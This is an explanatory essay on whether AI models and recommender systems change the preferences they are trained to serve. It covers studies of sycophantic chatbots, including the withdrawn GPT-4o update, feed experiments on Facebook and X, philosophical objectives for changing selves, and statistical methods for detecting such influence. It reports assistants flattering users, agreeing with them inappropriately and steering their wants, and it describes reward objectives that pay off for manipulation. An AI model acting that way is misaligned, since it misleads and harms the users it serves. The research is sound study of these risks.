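Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of user profiles. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person when it shouldn't, and sent them to 14 models. Putting that person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations with an invented person also raised it, even when that was a different person, while a long stretch of neutral analysis lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore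 seems to come from having any personal material in the context. For the health-anxious user, the assistant's note could make it more likely to agree that a harmless headache sounds serious.

Flattery can also enter training without any user feedback. Developers often have a language model judge answers in place of people. In a small experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues told such a judge to value qualities like supportiveness and social harmony. A model trained on its judgments agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge downplayed those qualities. So if an assistant becomes more flattering, its developer can't assume that users' changing preferences are the cause.

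### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users' ratings helped change GPT-4o, an assistant already in wide use. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Late on 27 April, it changed the assistant's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes, including the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens generally. None of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

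OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

The episode is good evidence that real ratings can push a widely used assistant towards flattery, though OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no estimate of how much the ratings contributed. The flattering version was available for only a few days, so slow changes in what people wanted had little time to occur.

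### Taking things out of a feed

The largest experiments on real people concern social media. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting users.

One of these experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), classified people with an internal Facebook model. The model scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning) and counts anyone above 0.5 as conservative. The researchers randomly chose some of 23,377 users and pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared each chosen user's predicted leaning. For three months, such sources supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

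The change had no measurable effect on any of eight planned measures of attitudes, including political extremity and hostility to the other party. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation is roughly the typical spread in people's answers). However, users became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that still reached them. A system trained on engagement rates might treat this as a growing preference for such posts, even though the users' attitudes had not measurably changed.

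Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

Both experiments took away something people had lived with for a long time. If years of ranked feeds had already shaped someone's views, three months without them might not undo the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises another possibility, that ranking algorithms influence people indirectly by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which changes what everyone writes. An experiment that alters only some users' feeds can't detect this, because those users still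 see posts written for the old algorithm.

### Reranking hostile posts

Researchers can also look for influence by changing the content most likely to have an effect. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the summer before the 2024 election. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants saw far fewer flagged posts for a week and others saw more. Each group had its own control group.

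People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0 to 100 scale, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare this with about three years of change in American attitudes. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in a survey the day after the experiment. Because the survey came so soon, the study can't show how long the change in warmth lasted.

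The reranking changed people's attitudes, but the study detected no significant effect on how often they visited X, shared posts or liked them. A system trained on these behaviors would therefore have received little feedback reflecting the change in attitudes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments that only remove an algorithm can miss lasting effects of having used it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one showing only accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

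Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching also increased engagement, but it did not change party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

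The individual policy effects on X ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. Their earlier study could have missed effects this small, although it measured different attitudes on a different platform.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among people who had already been using it, 22.4% of those who moved to the chronological feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4% of those who kept the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's influence outlasts its use. Their explanation is that people new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative accounts, whose posts they continue to see after turning it off. Of these new users, 11.7% followed at least one such account, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. In a smaller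 sample whose feeds the researchers could inspect, exposure to the algorithm had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds by 9 percentage points.

This makes persistence plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers never switched the algorithm on and later off again for the same person, so they could not observe whether a change they had caused lasted. The algorithm may never have influenced the people who were already using it. They differed from the other participants, who had actively chosen to avoid it. Adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that traits they did not measure could explain part of it.

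Following an account is also feedback that affects what the person sees next. The study therefore captured a short version of the loop, in which exposure changed both attitudes and behaviour, and the behaviour changed later feeds. Sorting people may have contributed little to these changes, since the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, Republicans and Independents alike. However, Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the change in attitudes.

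### Chatbots that take the user's side

For chatbots, the best evidence comes from experiments on flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to take their side or to disapprove of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more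 inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people read a single reply about an invented conflict, and the effects on judgment were larger. Telling some of them that a person had written the reply didn't change those effects.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The higher ratings don't show a change in preferences, since people usually like hearing that they are right. But the conversation may also have raised the ratings by convincing people that they were right, because someone who believes that will probably think a chatbot that agrees with them gives good advice.

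The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant. There were 1,364 participants, and those with an AI talked to it 12 times. The main differences between the flattering and neutral assistants, on seven-point scales, were:

- People with the flattering assistant were closer to being as willing to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral assistant.
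- They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent about as much time with other people.
- They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56.

The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A separate experiment with 592 people supports this. After one conversation with the flattering assistant, participants expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand. If people now expect more from their friends, that would be close to an induced preference shift. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early in the trial and then persisted, so it doesn't look like a loop that grows stronger every week. Some changes occurred without flattery, just as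 several in *Tailored to you* occurred without a profile.

The three-week trial included a group with no AI, but that group answered only the first and last surveys. The researchers measured advice-seeking and social satisfaction between those surveys, so the results for both compare a flattering assistant with a neutral one, not with using no AI.

In a final experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled. Asked which they would most like to keep using, 54.6% chose the flattering one, the kind that had made others less satisfied with their social lives. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants made this choice after a few minutes, not weeks of flattery, so it probably reflects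 a taste they already had.

### How much of the loop each study covers

The table sets each study against the five steps of the loop.

| Study | Classification | Different treatment | Change in people | Change in feedback | System learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, learned in training | Yes | No, except for a scripted reaction in one task | Simulated ratings only | Yes |
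| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, profile test | Supplied by the researchers | Yes | Not studied | Not studied | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Not established | Not established | Not measured | Real ratings, but no evidence that they had changed | Yes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Yes, by political leaning | Yes | None found | Higher rate of engagement with like-minded posts | No |
| Guess and colleagues | No | Yes, at random | None found | Less time and activity | No |
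| Piccardi and colleagues | Of posts, not people | Yes, at random | Yes | None found | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, at random | Yes | Yes | Only through the accounts people follow |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Yes, at random | Yes, in judgment of a conflict | Higher ratings for flattery | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No | Yes, at random | Yes, small | Choice of assistant, measured in other people | No |

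None of these studies follows the whole loop from classification to changed preference to retraining. Williams and colleagues cover the most steps, but their simulated users could not develop new tastes. They say that repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and could be unethical, because the model might learn to encourage drug use or violence.

The separate findings can be combined into a sequence: a profile makes a model agree more, people rate agreement highly, and training on their ratings makes the next model more agreeable. Each step has some evidence behind it, but the same sequence could occur if people had always liked agreement and their preferences never changed. Showing that a system changes the preferences it is trained to serve would require evidence that people rate answers differently because of how the system has treated them, and that the system then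 learns from the difference.

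## Which preferences should the system serve once a person has changed?

A developer who proves that an assistant has changed what its users want must still decide whether to undo the change, leave it alone or encourage it. The size of the change doesn't settle this. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's to exercise have identical numbers, so a detector that flagged one would also flag the other. A developer could try to add the information that distinguishes the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard in practice to get all of it from people, especially in the form of rewards.

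To test the possible answers, we can compare the health-anxious user with someone whom a classification helped. Suppose Ruth has always thought of herself as lazy and asks her assistant for pep talks. The assistant infers and notes that she "loses track of long tasks", and starts breaking her work into short steps. At first she finds this patronising and rates it poorly. Then she asks about the note, recognises herself in it and sees a doctor, who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A year later she wants short steps, has no use for pep talks, and feels she understands her own life better. Her case has the same five steps as the health-anxious user's, and both users end up giving high ratings.

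### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight training objectives, which differ in whose preferences are used to evaluate the system's actions. In one of their cases, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. In another, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor ended up in, Taylor would consider staying undecided the worst outcome.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | A case that defeats it |
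|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as they are then | Bob: converting him pays from the third day |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything that happened | Bob: converting him pays even on a single day |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, about everything that happens | Derek: the system pushes him into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Derek: he would have kept his ambition, so the system still pushes him |
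| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Taylor: the system may not help with the choice |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | A reader who trusts a news site: clickbait wins |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Bob and Diana: the developer has to know the right answer beforehand |
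| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Diana: only doing nothing is allowed |

They conclude that each objective either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. They acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide what counts as harmful. A reader who thinks Derek should write poetry at any cost would fill in the last column differently.

The natural shifts and constrained objectives also depend on the no-AI baseline, which may be the wrong comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. For the health-anxious user, it could be a sensible family doctor, who would also influence the user.

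### Serving the original preferences

A system that judges every outcome by a person's original preferences can keep that person from changing, even though it seems to have nothing to gain from changing those preferences itself. Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. It would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifted back to his earlier views, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer fits the reward model. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the model now and then might not help, because a person in this position may ask for more of the same.

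The objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek originally values being a poet above all but doesn't pursue poetry on his own. His assistant could motivate him to, and under this objective the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. He then comes to hate it, and by his new preferences each further step is worth −10 points. The system ignores this because it evaluates outcomes only by his original preferences.

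An assistant trained this way would give Ruth pep talks for the rest of her life. For the health-anxious user, the result depends on which preferences the developer counts as original. The user would have accepted a two-line answer at the start, but rated the soothing ones highly from the first week, so a reward model fitted to those ratings would favour soothing answers forever. If the developer had instead asked whether the user wanted to spend every evening checking symptoms, the user would probably have said no.

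Ratings of single answers don't measure how a series of answers affects a person. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, so the functions have no natural way to represent a wish not to become a certain kind of person.

### Serving the final preferences

People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to score the system by their final preferences. But the system can then raise its score by changing those preferences. Ten days of conspiracy theories are worth 1,000 points to Bob after his conversion, while ten days of being left alone are worth 100 to the original Bob. Real-time reward at least penalizes the system for his dislike on the first day. Final reward removes that penalty, so any method of persuasion that works before the end increases the system's reward.

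Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of RLHF similar to this objective, because an answer can sway its raters before they judge it.

A similar idea appears in public policy. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) examines when a government may "nudge" its citizens, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a canteen menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people who were well informed and thinking clearly would be glad of it afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul, writing with Sunstein, objected that some choices change the chooser's values. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone to adopt a child even though they prefer a child-free life. The new parent bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the parent's values.

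The health-anxious user is glad to have the long answers, and Ruth is glad to have her short steps. Since both approve of their changes in hindsight, a developer can't use that approval to tell the two changes apart.

### Influence that every set of preferences accepts

The most cautious of the eight objectives tries to avoid choosing a judge. Let EU(π; θ) be the total reward that a policy π can be expected to earn if preferences θ judge every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

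EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ) for every θ the person could reach

ParetoUD considers only policies that meet this condition, and picks one that none of the others can beat on one set of preferences without doing worse on another. Helping Taylor to become a cook meets the condition, since the undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all prefer it to staying stuck. Converting Bob and getting Diana off the couch both fail, because the original Bob and the tired Diana would much rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that developers might then ask whether to build the system at all.

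One of their lesser-known examples points to a second problem, which matters more for the health-anxious user. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his daily score from −1 to 0 under his original preferences, but the same day scores −5 under his new ones, mostly because he is now worried.

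Making Charlie anxious still passes the test, because the test holds his level of worry fixed within each set of preferences. Anxious Charlie would be anxious whether he drank one unit or two, so the worry doesn't affect the comparison, and he prefers two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. Even a rule designed to harm nobody by their own standards can permit a system to make someone anxious, because the rule never compares being anxious with being calm.

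The rule could fail the health-anxious user in the same way. The early and late user both like soothing answers, so both might accept them. A user who had learned to live without checking might object, but under the rule that objection counts only if some policy could produce such a user. The rule could therefore allow the change that did harm. It would probably also have forbidden the short steps that helped Ruth, because her early self disliked them.

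### Past and future desires

Long before AI models were trained on people's preferences, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether a desire still counts once the person no longer has it. Some desires matter to us only while we still have them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they still feel like it then. Other desires don't have this condition. In one of Parfit's examples, a man works for fifty years to help save Venice and wants it to survive whether or not he goes on caring about it, but then his taste in architecture changes.

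Parfit doubted that someone who once longed to be a poet, but no longer does, has a strong reason to write poems now. But if people may ignore past desires because they no longer have them, it is harder to insist that they give full weight to future desires. This weakens the case for both initial and final reward, and seems to favour present desires. It doesn't justify real-time reward, however, because Parfit was asking what a person has reason to do, and nobody in his examples benefits from choosing what the person will want next. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts even the argument's first step, that desires we no longer care about give us no reason to act.

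The distinction between the two kinds of desire is still useful. A preference for short answers is probably conditional on its lasting, so an assistant can stop serving it when it fades. A wish not to be ruled by worry is more like the wish to save Venice, because the user wanted it for their later self too, even if that later self no longer minded being ruled by worry.

### Preferences adapted to circumstance

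Jon Elster's model of a preference that adapts to circumstance is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's concern is that the fox's preference changes without the fox noticing, unlike that of someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for a related concern, that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Satisfying such preferences may only reinforce the effects of those surroundings.

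A user who gets only long, soothing answers could come to find short ones careless in much the same way. But adaptation isn't always bad. Someone who can no longer run might come to love swimming, and few people would want an assistant to undo that. Elster's account gives a reason to be suspicious of a preference that formed unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the preference is bad.

### Choices that change the chooser

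Asking the person beforehand may not settle the question, because, as Paul's work on transformative experience points out, some experiences, such as having a child, change what people value, and people can't fully know in advance what those experiences will be like. Ruth could not have said at the start whether she would want to live with her diagnosis, because she didn't yet know how it would make sense of her past. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that such experiences are mostly inaccessible to an AI assistant too, and that a system which learns only from a user's history gives no weight to the user's future selves. It recommends updating the system's picture of the user's values quickly. Ruth would then stop getting pep talks, but for the health-anxious user, the assistant would only adopt the induced preference sooner.

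Pettigrew offers the most exact way to combine the selves. Each self gives a value to a whole possible life, and the person deciding takes a weighted average. The present self may count for more, but owes the other selves at least some weight unless their values are morally abhorrent. These are his numbers for two people who might adopt:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
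| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Both keep their original values if they don't adopt. Suppose the present self counts three times as much as the future one. For the first person, life as a parent is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the second, it is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120. Pettigrew would allow a nudge towards parenthood only if parenthood has the higher weighted average both before and after, so he would accept it for the first person and reject it for the second. The second verdict is more striking because that person, though unhappy as a parent, prefers parenthood at both times, so a rule that required only their approval before and after would have allowed the nudge.

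The health-anxious user resembles the unhappy parent. The user prefers soothing answers in both January and June, but by June their life as a whole seems worse to them. Ruth resembles the happy parent, who would have declined the change but came to value it enormously. This is the first method here that handles both cases well, because it takes into account how good each life seems as a whole as well as which option the person prefers.

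An assistant lacks that information. A thumbs-up compares one answer with another and doesn't measure whether the person's life has got worse. Pettigrew admits that people's weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any.

The method also favours changes that make people enthusiastic. With the happy parent's numbers, the future self needs only a thirtieth of the weight for adoption to come out ahead, so a system that could make people ecstatic about anything would easily pass. Bob's numbers are less extreme. If they represented the value of whole lives, converted Bob and energised Diana would each need more than 55% of the weight. Diana might well give her energised self that much, but the original Bob would not give it to the conspiracy theorist. The weights can therefore separate two cases that the rewards could not, but only because people judge for themselves how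 much weight the future self deserves.

### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge how a preference changed, without deciding which preference is better. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems must neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. The second duty matters because a system that froze everyone's values would fail people like Ruth, even though it would never manipulate anybody. Ammann's preliminary account bases legitimacy on self-determination, which is roughly how far people can direct or refuse a change while it is happening.

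*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar distinction to people whose moral judgements shift between sessions. It argues that a system should follow a later judgement if it reflects fuller deliberation, but might ignore one that the person reached without considering all the information.

Sharma and colleagues turned the idea into criteria for reading real chats. Signs of legitimate development include a user who pushes back, arrives at a position that fits their deeper commitments, and speaks of having decided for themselves. Signs of distortion include a user who adopts the AI's moral view wholesale and later rejects it, or who feels talked into it. The criteria for distortion require explicit evidence that the user blames the AI's influence for the change or the regret. This avoids false accusations, but it misses anyone who is content with how they have changed, as people in a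 stabilising loop normally are.

Ruth's change looks legitimate by these standards because she saw the note, questioned it and took it to a doctor. The health-anxious user never knew there was a note and took no part in what followed.

Even if the assistant had shown the user the note and the user had replied, "Yes, that's me, please be thorough," they could have agreed to every step and still ended up just as anxious. A person's ability to question a change can also weaken as the change goes on, so agreement in June may mean less than agreement in January. Pettigrew raises a related objection to the view that people are autonomous if they endorse their goals on reflection, since the nudged parent meets that condition. He concludes that the wrong is an abuse of power, which occurs when a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, shapes what they want. A company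 whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people every week could plausibly be such an actor, even if each of them would say that they had made up their own mind.

### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one of whom also led the eight-objective comparison, think that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant because people construct them from their values and reasons. Working out what someone would want if they were better informed would help with a user who wrongly believes that most headaches mean tumours, but it wouldn't settle which preferences to serve when a person's values have changed and the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards for its social role, such as what makes a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

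We already judge human helpers this way. A doctor who reassured the health-anxious user every evening would be practising badly, however grateful the user was. A good doctor would help the user manage with less reassurance. Someone advising Ruth could reasonably mention that trouble with long tasks sometimes has a medical explanation, suggest an assessment and leave the diagnosis to a professional. Neither the doctor nor the adviser would have to decide which of the person's selves is the true one.

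However, somebody has to write the standards, and people disagree about what good help is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should count, and favour agreement among the people affected over averaging everyone's preferences. Even a fair negotiation would draw on views that AI systems may have influenced. If millions of people come to expect endless patience and reassurance from a machine, they may decide that a good assistant should provide them. One user's profile can't change the standard in this way, and a standard that many people have argued over should be harder to shift than one person's ratings. But roles that exist only because of AI, such as the companion that remembers everything, have no older practice to compare with, whereas medicine had centuries to work out how a doctor should treat a worried patient before anyone could consult a chatbot.

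## How could the effect be detected?

A company's existing measures of accuracy, calibration and satisfaction, which a developer would probably check first, can fail to show that a system is changing its users. All three can look good once the system and its users have settled into a stable state, as they do when the streaming service publishes 60%.

Such figures can mislead hospitals too. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to spare dying cancer patients pointless radiotherapy. It predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing and treats only the patients with the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, so the model separates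 long survivors from short survivors better than before. In other cases the same improvement accompanies better care, depending on whom the hospital treated previously and whether the predicted outcome is a good one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their model, if predictions are well calibrated on data from both before and after launch, then using them changed nothing. A model that was right before launch and wrong afterwards may therefore have changed people. The streaming service's first figure was right before launch and 15 points off afterwards, until retraining erased the gap. A company that keeps its old models and pre-launch data can still find the gap, though a change in fashion could also have caused it.

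Few methods exist for monitoring a system over time in this way. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) identifies only one earlier work on monitoring models whose predictions affect outcomes. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) provides confidence regions for the stable model that account for unfinished retraining. A developer could use these to estimate where the system is heading, but not what people would have wanted without it.

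### Why more data may not help

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why collecting more data from the same system often doesn't help detect the effect. A prediction is usually a fixed function of a person's features, so people with the same features get the same prediction, and nobody can observe how a different prediction would have affected them.

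Suppose an assistant counts the questions about symptoms that a user asks in the first week. If the count is x, it predicts 2x requests for reassurance in the third month and adjusts its answers to match. Users then make 3x requests. Worried people may make 3x requests whatever the assistant predicts. Alternatively, they may have been going to make only x requests, and each predicted request led to one more, which gives x + 2x = 3x. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, even with a billion users. They differ only in what would happen if the assistant used a different prediction rule. If it predicted x requests instead of 2x, users would make 3x requests under the first explanation and 2x under the second.

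The quantity to estimate is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang give three conditions under which ordinary records are enough to estimate it:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so that similar people sometimes get different ones. A company might already add random noise to protect privacy, and in simulations even a little was enough.
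- The prediction is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect is. If the assistant predicts x² and the direct effect of x is known to be a straight line, any bend in the outcome must come from the prediction.
- The predictions come in steps. If the assistant saves the note "anxious about health" whenever a score passes 0.7, users at 0.69 and 0.71 should be nearly identical apart from the note. A jump in what they later want would point to the note as the cause.

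The last two conditions also require that the effects of the features and the prediction simply add together. A straight-line relationship would be hard to defend for preferences, because a worried person's need for reassurance might rise in a curve even without the prediction. The comparison around a cut-off is more convincing, but it mainly measures the effect on people near the cut-off.

All three approaches need a record of what the system predicted for each person, which few datasets contain. Even with that record, including the predictions in the analysis can make forecasts for a new model worse than leaving them out. This happened in a simulation, based on US census data, in which none of the conditions held.

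The method also assumes that predictions affect the outcome but not the person's features. This assumption fails for an assistant that people have used for months, because a user's features include past questions, which the assistant's earlier answers helped to shape.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how researchers used this approach in Wisconsin schools to test whether a statewide early-warning system for dropout had affected students. If the warnings worked, telling a school that a student was at high risk should have made that student less likely to drop out.

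### What random assignment reveals

In the streaming example, the true share is 0.3 + 0.5θ when the service publishes θ. A developer who has only seen the stable model knows only that the true share is 0.6 when the service publishes 0.6. The developer would see the same result if the true share were 0.6 regardless of the published figure, or if it always equaled the published figure.

Suppose the service shows one random group of viewers a predicted share of 0.2 and another group 0.6. The first group ends at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in predictions gives the strength of the response, (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5. Extending the line through these two points back to a predicted share of zero gives 0.3, but the service needs a third group that sees no prediction to learn what people want when it publishes nothing.

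Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this idea into a test that a developer could run before training any model. They assign one of two predictions to each person by coin toss and check whether the outcomes differ. For a standard significance test at the 5% level, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' shares and d is the difference between them. For shares of 0.4 and 0.6, this gives about 48 people. That is too optimistic for planning a study, because at this size the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 97 people per group.

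Small effects take many more people to detect. The formula gives about 4,800 people per group for telling 50% from 52%, but an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 9,800 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the effects that can't be detected with a given number of people.

Their simplest test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone alike. If a label made half its recipients want more reassurance and half want less, the average might not change. Researchers studying user profiles should therefore decide beforehand which kinds of people to examine separately.

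### Designs a company could use

Assigning the label at random gives the clearest evidence of the label's own effect, but it means giving people labels that may be false. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests can be unethical. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that a lender would have to set people's interest rates at random, which regulation currently rules out. Telling an assistant that a calm person is anxious about health could cause the harm under study, so the experiment becomes harder to justify as the effect becomes more plausible.

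A company could test for the effect more gently by randomly withholding a label from some of the people who would otherwise have received it, or by varying labels only where its classifier is unsure. It could also test a harmless label first. The company should get participants' consent and tell them afterwards what it did.

Another option is to keep a random group of users without personalisation for months. This avoids false labels, and many companies could do it easily. But these users still talk to an assistant, so they don't show what people's preferences would be without AI. They may also leave more often because the service suits them less, which can shift the group's average taste even if no individual's taste has changed. Researchers therefore have to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who left.

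Researchers can also switch the system off and measure again weeks later. A difference that disappears at once was probably a response to the situation, while one that lasts is more likely to be a changed preference. The delay adds uncertainty because people may meanwhile move to a rival assistant or lose a preference that was real. The same people also have to go through both stages, which didn't happen in the experiment on X's feed.

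Questions asked outside the system avoid some of the problems with clicks and ratings, because people can say what they want without affecting their next recommendation. But people are poor judges of where a want came from. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) let 14 YouTube users explore maps of their own viewing histories, which covered three years on average. One was surprised by how much time they had spent on videos they "didn't really want to watch". Another wondered whether their map had changed because of them, the algorithm or something else. Outside questions can therefore reveal a gap between what people watch and what they want, but identifying its cause requires random assignment.

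### When one person's label affects another

Most of these designs assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, but viewers can influence each other by talking about films. Suppose the response of 0.5 has two parts, 0.3 from the figure a person sees and 0.2 from the figures their friends see. If the service assigns 0.2 and 0.6 to individuals at random, everyone's friends see 0.4 on average. The groups then end at 0.44 and 0.56, a difference of 0.12 for a difference of 0.4 in the figures, so the estimated response is only 0.3. Assigning the same figure to everyone in a town would capture the full 0.5, provided most friendships stay within a town. This would take many towns, because people in the same town resemble each other.

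The groups can also influence each other through training. If a company retrains one shared model on everybody's feedback, users without profiles soon get answers shaped by the feedback of users with profiles. This makes the groups more alike, so comparing them underestimates the effect. To prevent this, the company has to stop retraining during the study or train a separate copy of the model on each group's feedback.

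### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the formal definition of performative power, the measure of how far a firm can steer people. Let z(u) be some data about person u under the firm's current algorithm, and z_f(u) the same data if the firm switched to algorithm f. Performative power is

P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

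Here dist is any distance measure that suits the question, and E is the expected value. Suppose the streaming service now publishes 0.6, and z(u) is the probability that a person likes the films. Publishing 1 would raise everyone's probability by 0.2, and publishing 0 would lower it by 0.3. The service's power is therefore 0.3.

The definition measures power by the most effective option, so any single experiment gives a lower bound on it. A trial of 0.8 would move people by 0.1, so the service would know that its power was at least 0.1. Researchers don't need to know why people respond or what the firm is trying to achieve. Hardt and colleagues were able to reuse an older study of search adverts, in which the top slot earned 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, a rise of 21%.

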